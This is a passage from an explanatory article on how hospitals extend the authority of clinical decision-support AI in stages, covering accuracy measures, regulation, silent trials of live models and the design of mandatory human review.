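# Staged deployment of clinical decision-support AI and the criteria for extending its authority

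## What the tools do and how their authority is divided into stages

Clinical decision-support AI is software that uses a learned model to inform or propose a decision about a patient's care. A learned model is a program that learns its rules from past examples, such as earlier patients' records, whereas older software followed rules that people wrote by hand. Hospitals use these tools to flag patients who are getting worse, sort scans by urgency, draft notes, and suggest diagnoses or treatments. A clinician usually makes the decision, but in a few pilots the software makes it within narrow limits.

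A hospital can extend the software's authority in stages, from advising to acting. At each stage, it lets the software do a little more or checks its work a little less closely. A step up is a promotion and a step back is a demotion. The obvious evidence for a promotion, high overall accuracy, is weak, partly for simple arithmetical reasons.

### Three kinds of tool

A sepsis alert system uses vital signs, laboratory results and diagnoses from the electronic record to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It updates this risk score as new data arrive. When the score passes a set threshold, the system alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient, orders blood tests or starts antibiotics. When the score stays below the threshold, the system sends no message. Alerts for other kinds of deterioration work the same way.

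Image-triage tools change only the order in which radiologists read scans. For example, a tool checks a head CT as soon as the scanner produces it, and if it flags a suspected bleed, the scan moves up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the tool's errors cause delays. If it misses a bleed, that scan waits behind the ones it flagged.

The newest tools use language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They take the patient's record, often with messages or questionnaire answers, and produce a proposed treatment, a draft order, or a prescription renewal. In most settings a clinician reads and signs the draft, but in pilots in Utah the software itself renews or issues certain prescriptions.

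One product can perform several of these functions. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a company's design for reporting software, notes that transcribing a radiologist's speech, suggesting a finding and triaging urgent cases carry different risks, and calls for each to be validated separately. Permission should therefore be given for each function rather than for the whole product. It should take the form of limited authority, an explicit list of what the tool may do, for which patients, and with whose approval.

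### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a sepsis alert runs during 10,000 hospital stays, and the patient develops sepsis in 200 of them. These figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic enough to illustrate the measures.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 120 (true positives) | 380 (false positives) | 500 |
| No alert | 80 (false negatives) | 9,420 (true negatives) | 9,500 |
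| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Five common measures come straight from these counts.

- Accuracy is the share of all stays that the tool sorted correctly: 9,540 of 10,000, or 95.4%. It leaves out which kind of mistake the tool made.
- Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert: 120 of 200, or 60%. It leaves out how many false alarms the staff had to answer along the way.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the tool stayed quiet: 9,420 of 9,800, or 96.1%. It leaves out the missed cases.
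- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were right: 120 of 500, or 24%. It leaves out everyone who set off no alert.
- Negative predictive value is the share of quiet stays that were rightly quiet: 9,420 of 9,500, or 99.2%. It leaves out how rare the condition was to begin with.

Software that never sounded an alert would score 98% for accuracy on the same patients, higher than the working tool, but would miss everyone with the condition. When a condition is rare, accuracy depends mostly on the patients who don't have it. None of the five measures records timing either, so an alert that arrives after the doctor has started antibiotics still counts as a true positive. Filling in the table also requires knowing the true state of all 10,000 patients, including the 9,500 who set off no alert.

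The counts also depend on the alert threshold, the score at which the tool issues an alert. Lowering it might let the tool catch 160 of the 200 cases, but with 1,440 false alarms. Sensitivity would rise to 80% and accuracy would fall to 85.2%, so a hospital that chose its threshold by accuracy would keep the higher one and miss 40 more patients with sepsis. Someone has to judge how harmful each kind of error is before choosing a threshold.

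To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The AUC does not measure how the tool performs at the one threshold that the ward will use. Calibration is the match between stated risk and what happens. If a well-calibrated tool gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about one in ten of them will develop the condition. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) lists two ways to measure calibration: the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy but can change with how the analyst groups the scores. Calibration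 does not measure whether the tool can tell patients apart, so a program that gave every patient in the example a 2% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

### The ladder of stages

A cautious hospital takes a new tool through five stages, and the people who see the output change at almost every one.

| Stage | Who sees the output | Who can stop it | What harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
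| Retrospective test | Developers and researchers, on old records | The researchers; the care is already over | None to those patients, though a flattering result can mislead whoever plans the next stage |
| Silent operation | A study team, but not the staff giving care | The study team | Little directly; the team may see a danger that the ward does not |
| Review before effect | The clinician responsible for the case | That clinician, before anything reaches the patient | The clinician accepts a wrong output, or loses time on false alarms |
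| Review after effect | Whoever receives the result at once; a reviewer later | The reviewer, from the moment of review onward | Whatever happens before the reviewer gets there |
| Sampled review | Whoever receives the result at once; a reviewer for some cases | For most cases nobody, unless a patient or pharmacist notices | An error can stand, and can recur in many patients before a sample catches it |

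In silent operation, also called shadow mode or a silent trial, the tool runs on live cases but the people giving care cannot see its output. In mandatory review, a qualified person must check every output, either before or after it takes effect.

Mandatory review before an action takes effect protects patients very differently from mandatory review afterwards, which is closer to an audit than a safeguard when the action is hard to reverse. For example, a doctor who reads a blood thinner renewal before it goes to the pharmacy can prevent a wrong dose. If the doctor reads it the next morning, the patient may already have taken two tablets by the time the doctor calls.

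Checking only a sample of outputs weakens the protection further. Suppose the software makes one serious error in every 1,000 outputs and reviewers check a random 5%. After 10,000 outputs, the software has made ten serious errors, and the chance that reviewers have seen none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Reviewing a tool's outputs does not catch cases where it produced none. In the sepsis example, a reviewer who checks every alert reads all 500 but sees none of the 9,500 stays without an alert, 80 of which the tool should have flagged. A silent false negative is a case that the tool wrongly failed to flag and that nothing in the workflow brings to anyone's attention. Moving the tool to a higher stage of authority does not make these cases any easier to see.

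Many of the stages appear in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the methods under consideration. They include retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs, shadow deployment, clinicians' adjudication of outputs and prospective studies before a product goes on sale, and periodic retesting and clinicians' review of a sample afterwards. The FDA presents these methods as options and does not require a product to pass one before moving to the next.

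### Wider powers and lighter checks

Promotion can change what a tool may do, how closely people check it, or both. For example, a hospital might let its sepsis software order a blood test, where before it only sent an alert, but still require a doctor to approve every order. A clinic might keep its prescription-renewal software limited to the same forty drugs but reduce the pharmacist's checks to one renewal in ten.

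Expanding the software's authority requires results from the new task or the new patients, because detecting sepsis well does not show that it can choose tests well. Reducing human checks requires evidence of what those checks have been catching, since a low correction rate might mean that the software rarely errs or that tired reviewers approve everything. If a hospital makes both changes on the same day and then sees more errors, it will struggle to find out which change caused the increase.

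Published scales of autonomy tend not to measure a tool's powers alone. The scale from Ye and colleagues comes closest. At L0 a language model explains general facts, at L1 it extracts and summarises records, at L2 it makes recommendations, and at L3 it prepares actions in other software, such as a draft order in a queue for sign-off. A person still oversees the tool at L3. Each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it.

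The FDA's discussion paper has four levels of activity, which Lenz lists as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The fourth level differs from the third only in removing the supervisor. The agency combines this scale with a second, the consequences of relying on a wrong output, so a tool with a modest function can still rank as risky if an error would have grave consequences. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper does not assign a level of scrutiny to each combination.

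A fuller attempt to tie authority to evidence comes from Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. They have in mind a system with fixed clinical rules at its base. A language model compares the output of those rules with the patient's record, cheaper models pass difficult cases to stronger ones, and people take what remains. Its authority comes in three levels:

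- Level 1, monitoring and alerting: the AI flags discrepancies and suspicious cases and takes no action itself.
- Level 2, validated recommendation support: it proposes alternatives, ranks cases for escalation and helps to prepare messages to clinicians, and a person reviews every output.
- Level 3, limited direct operational participation: it acts in clearly defined uses, under continued supervision.

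They argue that autonomy has to be earned through accumulated evidence, stability, control of risk and the results of real reviews, and should not follow automatically when a model performs well. They also note that a system of acceptable average quality can be dangerous if its worst errors fall in high-risk cases. The levels themselves do not solve that problem, because a sepsis alert sits at Level 1, the lowest, and a missed alert can be fatal.

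Zabolotnii and colleagues propose 16 metrics to make trust measurable. These include the override rate (the share of outputs that a human reviewer changes), the average review time per case, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the share of actions that stay within the tool's permitted bounds. They describe the set as a conceptual framework that still needs empirical validation. The paper contains no trial data and no thresholds, so a hospital could adopt all 16 metrics and still not know what override rate would justify Level 3.

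The list is also incomplete. It includes escalation precision, or positive predictive value, which is the share of escalated cases that needed escalating, but omits the share of cases needing escalation that the system escalated. It also has no metric that weights errors by the harm they do, although the paper argues at length that errors differ in importance.

### How far the ladder resembles a drug trial

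Drug developers also test in stages. After laboratory and animal work, they give the drug to a small group in phase 1, mainly to learn about safety and dose. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit in patients. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or standard treatment in a large group, usually with random assignment, and in phase 4 they follow its use in ordinary practice after approval. Both approaches increase exposure only as the evidence grows. Software has the advantage that silent operation gives results from live patients at very little risk to them, whereas testing a drug on patients always exposes them to it.

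The comparison with drugs fails because a tablet remains the same molecule after approval, while software changes, sometimes without any decision by the company that sells it. Many new tools run on a general-purpose model from another firm, and the FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to that firm's updates, according to Covington. Lenz adds that performance can drift without any discrete modification, though American quality rules tie new verification to design changes. A trial result may therefore describe a version that no hospital is using, so software updates need their own rules.

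Local conditions matter more as well. If the alert from the worked example were used in a hospital where sepsis is a quarter as common, the share of alerts that are right would drop from 24% to about 7%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. These may well change too, because the tool depends on how staff record observations and how soon the laboratory reports results.

An alert helps a patient only if a nurse reads it, believes it and has time to act, so the same software can help on one ward and do nothing on the next. Drugs also depend on people, since patients skip doses, but a drug does not work by persuading a busy professional.

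The FDA describes another model, based on the training of doctors. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency on a "competency-based approach" inspired by the way human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Lenz lists its elements as training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. This model fits the later stages better than drug phases do, because a junior doctor also works under close review before working under light review. It fits less well for the spread of errors, because a fault in a software version is present in every hospital that runs it, while a junior doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

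### Who decides on promotion

The developer decides what the tool is for and which version to release. If the law counts the tool as a medical device, a regulator decides whether the developer may sell it for that purpose. The hospital decides where to switch it on, at what threshold, and who checks it, so many of the decisions to extend the tool's authority belong to the hospital. Some hospitals build their own models and fill both roles. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He thinks neither commercial device rules nor an absence of rules suits them.

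In American law, the regulation of decision-support software depends on whether it counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version three weeks older, explains the four conditions that software must meet to avoid being classed as a device. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without directing it, and it must let the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. An image-triage tool fails the first condition because it analyses images. A sepsis alarm fails the last two because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision. The FDA considers urgency because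 it increases automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough independent checking. The time frame of a prediction can be enough to change a program's status. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program becomes a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

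A language model that gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments, with the basis for the ranking, can stay outside device law. The FDA will also not enforce its device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Software that advises patients directly is a device. Giving a tool more authority can therefore change its legal status, since a program that moves from listing options to issuing the prescription no longer counts as supporting a professional's judgement under the guidance.

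The United States has not yet written rules for generative tools. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has published a discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and comments on it closed on 19 October. In a question that bears directly on extending a tool's authority, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the FDA has suggested this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it.

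The European Union's AI Act requires both makers and users of high-risk AI systems to provide for human oversight. Article 14, in the 2024 text, requires the maker to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty yet applies to AI in medical devices. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, which include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The duties may change before then. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health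 committee backed removing requirements that the AI Act and device law both impose, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee, whose position is not yet law, also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

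## Running the tool silently on live patients

A model that scores well on old records can still fail when a hospital connects it to live ones. Running the model silently lets the hospital find this out without changing how staff give care. The value of a silent trial depends on its design, which varies widely among published trials.

### How a silent trial runs

The team first fixes the model version and the alert threshold so that it can't keep adjusting them during the trial until the results look good. It must also record which version produced each output. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software, installed at three institutions, for silent trials of pathology models. For each microscope slide, the program combines the slide's identity with the model's name and version into a key, which prevents the same version from processing a slide twice by accident and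 lets an auditor trace every result to its version.

Next the team connects the model to live data. Unlike tidy research data, live measurements arrive late, out of order or not at all. In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) describe their plan for a six-month silent trial in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto, of a model that estimates the risk of deterioration from bedside monitors. When they tested the data link, half the messages got through within 4.6 seconds, but a tenth took more than 64 seconds.

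Live data can also expose a mistake in how researchers chose their patients. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside the electronic record, warns against selecting patients using facts that nobody knows until after the prediction. For example, researchers might train a model on patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia, but on a live ward no patient has a final diagnosis yet.

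The system then stores each output where the treating staff cannot open it, along with the time and the data the model had at that moment. The time shows whether an alert came before the doctor acted. The log should also include failures. Campanella and colleagues list eligible cases that the system never finds, slides it cannot retrieve, jobs that crash and results that arrive too late to use. Leaving these out would make the tool look better than it is, since on the ward a patient without an output gets no help from it.

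Someone must then establish what happened to each patient without knowing the model's output, because a reviewer who knows that the tool flagged a scan will look harder for disease on it. For an outcome such as length of stay, the record is enough. Deterioration is harder to establish, because staff often prevent it and the record may not show that they did. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore recruit medical trainees who work in the unit but are not caring for its patients while they take part. A trainee goes to the bedside, scans a code and enters an estimate of the risk. The screen then shows the model's estimate, which the trainee can correct and annotate. Because the trainee's first answer is made without seeing the model's estimate, comparing it with the later answer shows how much the model influenced the trainee.

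Such checking takes expert time, so a team may check only a few cases. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* reports that a doctor and an informatics expert reviewed 100 patient encounters before UW Health, an American hospital group, switched on a screening tool for opioid misuse. The tool's sensitivity was 93%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 66% to 99%, so the tool could plausibly miss a third of patients with opioid misuse.

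The team compares outputs with outcomes for each subgroup and each week, as well as overall. A sudden fall in performance in one week suggests a change in the data, such as a new scanner or a software update. A fall confined to one group of patients may not show in the overall result. The team then decides whether to stop, repair the model or proceed, preferably using limits it wrote down before the tool produced its first output. A repaired model needs another trial on new patients, because the team used the earlier patients' data to find and fix the fault.

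Some faults show up before anyone checks patient outcomes. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, expected about two alarms a day from a children's sepsis model at Duke University's hospitals. They got about 30, with alarms for almost every emergency department patient within an hour of arrival. In the training data, the records of children with sepsis stopped when the sepsis began, after 40 hours on average, while the other records averaged 77 hours. The model had learned to associate short records with sepsis, and every new arrival has a short record. An earlier test on more recent patients had given an AUC of 0.94 but missed the fault because the researchers gave the model each whole record at once instead of hour by hour. When they removed the shortcut, the AUC on old records fell to 0.78.

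### The infant kidney trial

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of a failure and its repair, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine drains poorly. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually monitor children with hydronephrosis through repeated ultrasound scans over several years, and sometimes through tests that involve catheters and radiation. A model that identified the obstructed kidneys early could bring forward necessary operations and spare other children some of the tests.

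The researchers developed the model on 1,643 kidney observations from 294 children, holding back a fifth for testing. They set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because they considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated new patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions.

| Model and test data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
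|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, old images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of kidney added, first silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| New images saved as JPEG, age and side included, first silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| New images saved as JPEG, images only, first silent trial | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Retrained model, age and side included, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
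| Retrained model, images only, second silent trial | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The model performed no better than chance on live patients and flagged every kidney as obstructed. If clinicians had been using it, every family would have received a prediction of surgery.

The researchers found three differences between the old data and the new. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. Of the obstructed kidneys, 42% were on the right, up from 36%. The old images were JPEG files, a compressed format, while the new ones were PNG files.

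Kwong and colleagues treat all three as problems that they corrected, but their experiments suggest that the file format caused almost all of the trouble. Adding each patient's age and the side of the kidney to the model's inputs raised the AUC by only 0.01. Converting the new images to JPEGs before running the model raised it to about 0.85. In the second silent trial, on 711 observations from 202 children, the version without age and side did as well as the version with them. More testing on the old images could not have exposed the format problem, because those images were already in the format that the model was built for.

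The recovery looks less impressive at the threshold a clinic would use. In the second trial, the version with age and side flagged 97% of obstructed kidneys but cleared only 54% of the others. With that mix of patients, about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed.

The 97% is also less certain than it looks because it rests on 75 observations from 28 children. The researchers counted repeated scans of the same child as separate cases. Sensitivity for girls was 100%, but this was based on only six observations of obstructed kidneys. The researchers also defined obstruction by whether the child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

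### Length of stay and chest X-rays

A more recent silent trial had a better-defined outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built to help Great Ormond Street Hospital in London plan beds. It predicts from the first day's record whether a child with a heart condition will stay for one to three days or for longer. The hospital ran it on all 1,052 admissions to its heart services from January to June 2024 and stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. The researchers calculated the results separately for each month, using between 142 and 218 admissions each time.

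Accuracy fell from 88% on the test set to about 77% in the silent trial. Rigny and colleagues call these results consistent, but the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to about 23%. Sensitivity fell by about nine percentage points for both short and long stays. A program that always predicted a long stay would have been right for 73% of the children in the test set. A loss of 11 points might be tolerable for planning beds, but the team would have had a firmer basis for saying so if it had set a limit beforehand.

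Part of the fall may be due to the researchers' assumption that diagnosis codes were known on the first day. They assumed this because children often reach this specialist hospital with a preliminary diagnosis from their referring doctors. If staff added or corrected some codes later in the stay, the model learned from information it would not have on day one.

The National Health Service (NHS) in Greater Manchester ran an AI tool silently to choose its settings. The tool, a commercial product from Annalise, can detect 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, and each hospital has to decide which of these should move an X-ray up the reporting queue. In June and July 2024, the tool ran silently in seven NHS trusts on 13,802 consecutive X-rays that family doctors had requested. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for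 optimised lung cancer detection*, compared how often each abnormality appeared in these X-rays and in older ones from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

If any of 18 abnormalities triggered priority, the tool would move 11% of the new X-rays up the queue and catch 91% of the older cancers. With 41 abnormalities, it would catch 97% of the cancers but move up 38% of the X-rays. A group of radiologists, reporting radiographers and chest physicians chose 32, which caught 96% of the cancers and moved up 22% of the X-rays.

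The workload figures are solid because they come from the real flow of patients, but the cancer figures are much weaker evidence because nobody checked which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. The researchers assumed that 1% did (138 people), and they describe the results as indicative. They calculated a negative predictive value of 99.95% from this assumption, but at that prevalence, software that never prioritized an X-ray would score 99%.

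The older group included only cancers for which the original report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up, so the 96% does not cover cancers that the radiologist had overlooked. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that they also chose the 32 abnormalities with the help of the same X-rays on which they measured them. The authors include staff of Annalise and of Sectra, whose platform ran the product.

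### What published trials measure

Many silent trials lack a proper check of outcomes. A team led by Adelaide University screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 for *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* and found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI. The great majority reported measures such as the AUC and predictive values. Far fewer described checking the tool's outputs against the ground truth in the clinic where it ran, and those checks varied in thoroughness. A trial can report a predictive value without such a check by assuming the ground truth, as the Greater Manchester study did. The review also found relatively little about how staff would work with the tool or about consulting the people it would affect.

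Silent trials have no formal guidelines, and the review found that researchers disagree on what to call them and why they run them. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, criticizes some trials for using measures with no clinical use and others for reporting the bare minimum.

The published trials may also be unrepresentative. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review who previously worked at the Toronto children's hospital, says in Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* that the silent trial there was an "algorithm graveyard". If hospitals tend to drop failed models without publishing the results, the literature will contain too few failures.

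McCradden leads CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group that plans to agree on standards for silent trials and write guidance for hospitals. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals use such trials too rarely and for too few purposes. They want hospitals to also use them to choose risk thresholds, test how the tool fits into work on the ward, check fairness among local patients and involve those patients. The group prefers the name "translational trial" for this wider exercise, which would also cover law, costs and environmental effects. McCradden would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting an AI tool.

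The people who make this case often run the trials themselves. McCradden co-wrote both Toronto papers, and Mark Sendak co-wrote both the Duke study and the CANAIRI commentary. Their evidence is still persuasive on the main point, because the hydronephrosis and Duke papers describe how the researchers' own models failed.

### What hidden outputs leave unknown

Clinicians don't see the tool's outputs during a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether they would ignore correct alerts or act on false ones. The hydronephrosis trial could not show whether doctors would order more or fewer invasive tests with a tool that flags almost half of the unobstructed kidneys. The bedside method of Tonekaboni and colleagues gives some indication of how people respond, but a trainee who has one patient to assess and no treatment to decide on has an easier task than a nurse with six patients.

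Even simple practical problems can go unnoticed until people use the tool. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave its clinicians a language-model assistant called AI Consult. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), observers who sat with the clinicians found that slow computer systems often delayed the advice, a problem that pre-launch testing had missed.

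A silent trial also cannot show whether the tool improves care. *DEPLOYR* holds that the final test of a model is its causal effect on clinical and operational outcomes, and estimating that effect requires comparing care with and without the tool. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 article on designing AI around patient outcomes, says that before anyone pays for a randomised trial, a silent trial can measure an intermediate result that correlates with the outcome of interest.

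But silent operation can form one arm of such a comparison. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult and ran it silently for the rest. Its researchers could then compare visits where the clinician saw an alert with visits where the software would have issued one.

Treatment also complicates silent trials, because it changes the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a hidden tool flags 100 ward patients as at risk of cardiac arrest, and 40 of them would have an arrest without treatment. Staff notice 25 of the 40 and treat them in time. The trial then records 15 correct flags and 85 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 15%, although 40 patients were in danger. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn of the same effect in intensive care.

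Which figure matters depends on the decision. The 15% figure greatly understates how ill the patients were, but it may be closer to what alerts would add, since the staff had already found the other 25 patients without help.

The error can also be in the dangerous direction. If hospitals have always treated a certain group of patients intensively, most of them will have recovered, and the model will learn to rate such patients as low risk. Its predictions will look accurate throughout the silent trial because staff keep treating these patients as before. They may become inaccurate once clinicians see the low scores and treat these patients less intensively.

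A silent trial hides the model's output so that it can't influence doctors, but their decisions can still affect its predictions. A doctor who suspects a blood clot in the lung orders a D-dimer, a blood test that helps to rule one out, and the order appears in the record at once. If the model has learned from old records that such orders often precede a diagnosis of a clot, its score rises, and the trial later counts a correct prediction. In live use, that alert would only have told the doctor something they already suspected. The models that *DEPLOYR* tested in early 2023 ran when a clinician ordered a diagnostic test, so clinicians had already thought every patient in the test group worth testing.

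A team can measure this contamination if it has kept time-stamped outputs. It can separately count the cases that the model flagged before the first relevant test, referral or drug order. It can also rerun the model on the stored data without the inputs that reflect a clinician's suspicion. If performance drops sharply, the model was mostly relying on clinicians' judgement. Removing orders may not be enough, though, because nurses take more frequent measurements from patients who worry them, and the model can learn from the frequency alone.

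### The ethics of leaving warnings unread

Suppose a hidden score shows that a child is deteriorating, nobody tells the ward, and the child has a cardiac arrest that night. The usual defence of withholding the score is that the team had no good reason to trust it. Acting on every hidden warning would have meant about 30 calls a day at Duke, most of them needless, and treating every infant in the first Toronto trial as a suspected case of obstruction. The child also received the same care they would have received without the trial. The Toronto hospital's research ethics board used similar reasoning when it classed the intensive care study as minimal risk because the standard of care did not change.

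This defence weakens as results accumulate. By the fifth month of a six-month trial, the team may have good evidence that the warnings are right, and keeping them hidden then deprives patients of a benefit. Drug trials face the same problem, and many have an independent committee that reviews the results partway through and can end the trial early. A silent trial could have such a committee too.

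The defence also weakens once a qualified person has looked at the patient's data. Nobody learns anything from a score in a locked database, but if a radiologist on the study team opens a flagged head scan and sees a bleed, that doctor knows something urgent about a patient, even if the software is unproven. Staying silent because a protocol required it would be hard to justify. The Toronto design could produce a similar conflict, since it shows medical trainees the model's risk estimate at the bedside. A team can avoid the problem by arranging for nobody to look until the trial ends, but critics could fairly call that wilful blindness if checking would be quick and the danger is grave.

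Hospitals rarely ask patients for consent to silent operation. The Toronto board waived it because the risk was minimal and the unit lacked the staff to approach every patient. UW Health's review board waived it for the opioid screener. Great Ormond Street did not need it because the researchers used anonymised routine data. The Greater Manchester project ran as a service evaluation, which did not require formal ethics approval. Whether an ethics board reviews silent operation can therefore depend on whether the hospital calls it research. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) notes that the role of research ethics oversight in this field had received little study.

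There is also a scientific argument against asking patients for consent. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a trial in four Korean hospitals, argues that seeking individual consent could bias the selection of patients, because the tool is meant for everyone on the ward. All four ethics boards waived consent, even though staff in that trial see the predictions. The argument applies at least as well to silent trials, where staff do not see them.

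The case for telling patients about a silent trial is stronger than the case for requiring their signed consent. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review of legal and ethical duties, finds no need for a separate consent form for every background algorithm, but holds that patients should generally know when a hospital will use their data beyond ordinary care. A silent trial uses their data in this way. Italian law goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care, though this arguably doesn't cover silent trials, because clinicians don't see the tool's output.

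When Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, a 2023 review, found no clear consensus among patients on whether they would want to know AI predictions about themselves. A public notice would inform patients about the trial without shrinking the group it needs to study.

One compromise is a protocol for urgent findings, in which a clinician outside the care team reads the most alarming outputs as they arrive, checks them against the scan or the record, and calls the ward if the danger looks real. This protects some patients but changes the trial. If the clinician passes on 20 of a tool's 500 hidden alerts, that is only 4% of the alerts, but they concern the sickest patients, for whom an error would do most harm. The trial can no longer show what would have happened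 to those patients without the call. Ward staff who receive several accurate calls may also start to rely on them and watch their patients less closely.

The team can limit the damage by recording the tool's output and the clinician's verdict before anyone makes the call. It can then judge the alert by that verdict rather than by the patient's outcome, which treatment may change. It can also report the results with and without these cases. The clinician should review some unflagged cases as well, because checking only flagged patients introduces verification bias.

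Such a protocol suits image tools best, because a radiologist can confirm or dismiss a suspected bleed within minutes. A general risk score gives the outside clinician much less to check, since most of the evidence is observations the ward staff already have. For risk scores, a fixed end date and an independent review of the results partway through would probably help patients more than calls to the ward.

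## Mandatory human review and how much it catches

In mandatory review, a qualified person has to check every output before or after it takes effect. This can show how clinicians respond to the tool, which a silent trial can't do because they never see its output. The hospital wants the reviewer to keep wrong outputs from harming patients and to leave a record of corrections for judging the tool. Both depend on how often reviewers notice wrong outputs, and in experiments they often miss them.

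### Four ways to arrange the review

| Design | Errors it can prevent | Errors it only records | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides first, then sees the output | Wrong outputs that contradict the reviewer's own answer | Wrong outputs that the reviewer first contradicted but then accepted | A full assessment of every case, then a comparison |
| The reviewer sees the output first | Wrong outputs that the reviewer notices while reading | None, since an error that the reviewer accepts leaves no trace | Potentially the least, since the reviewer can simply approve |
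| Two reviewers work independently | Errors that only one of them accepts, if someone settles the difference before treatment | The same errors, if the comparison comes after treatment | Two assessments, and a third when they differ |
| Review follows the action | Repeated errors, and harm that is still building up | Errors that have already done their harm | The same reading time, but the patient does not wait for it |

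Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the first two designs by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the software's output with the X-ray, and eight had to record their own findings first. Those who decided first agreed with the software slightly less often (89% of findings against 91%), and the gap was wider for findings the software had flagged (65% against 71%). The two groups took similar times on average (191 seconds per X-ray for those who decided first, 189 for the others), but individual speeds varied so much that a small study could easily miss a real difference.

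The radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers on the second look. The 70 were about 5% of the answers that had differed from the software's. Deciding first protected the radiologists from the software's mistakes, but it also kept them from learning much from its correct answers.

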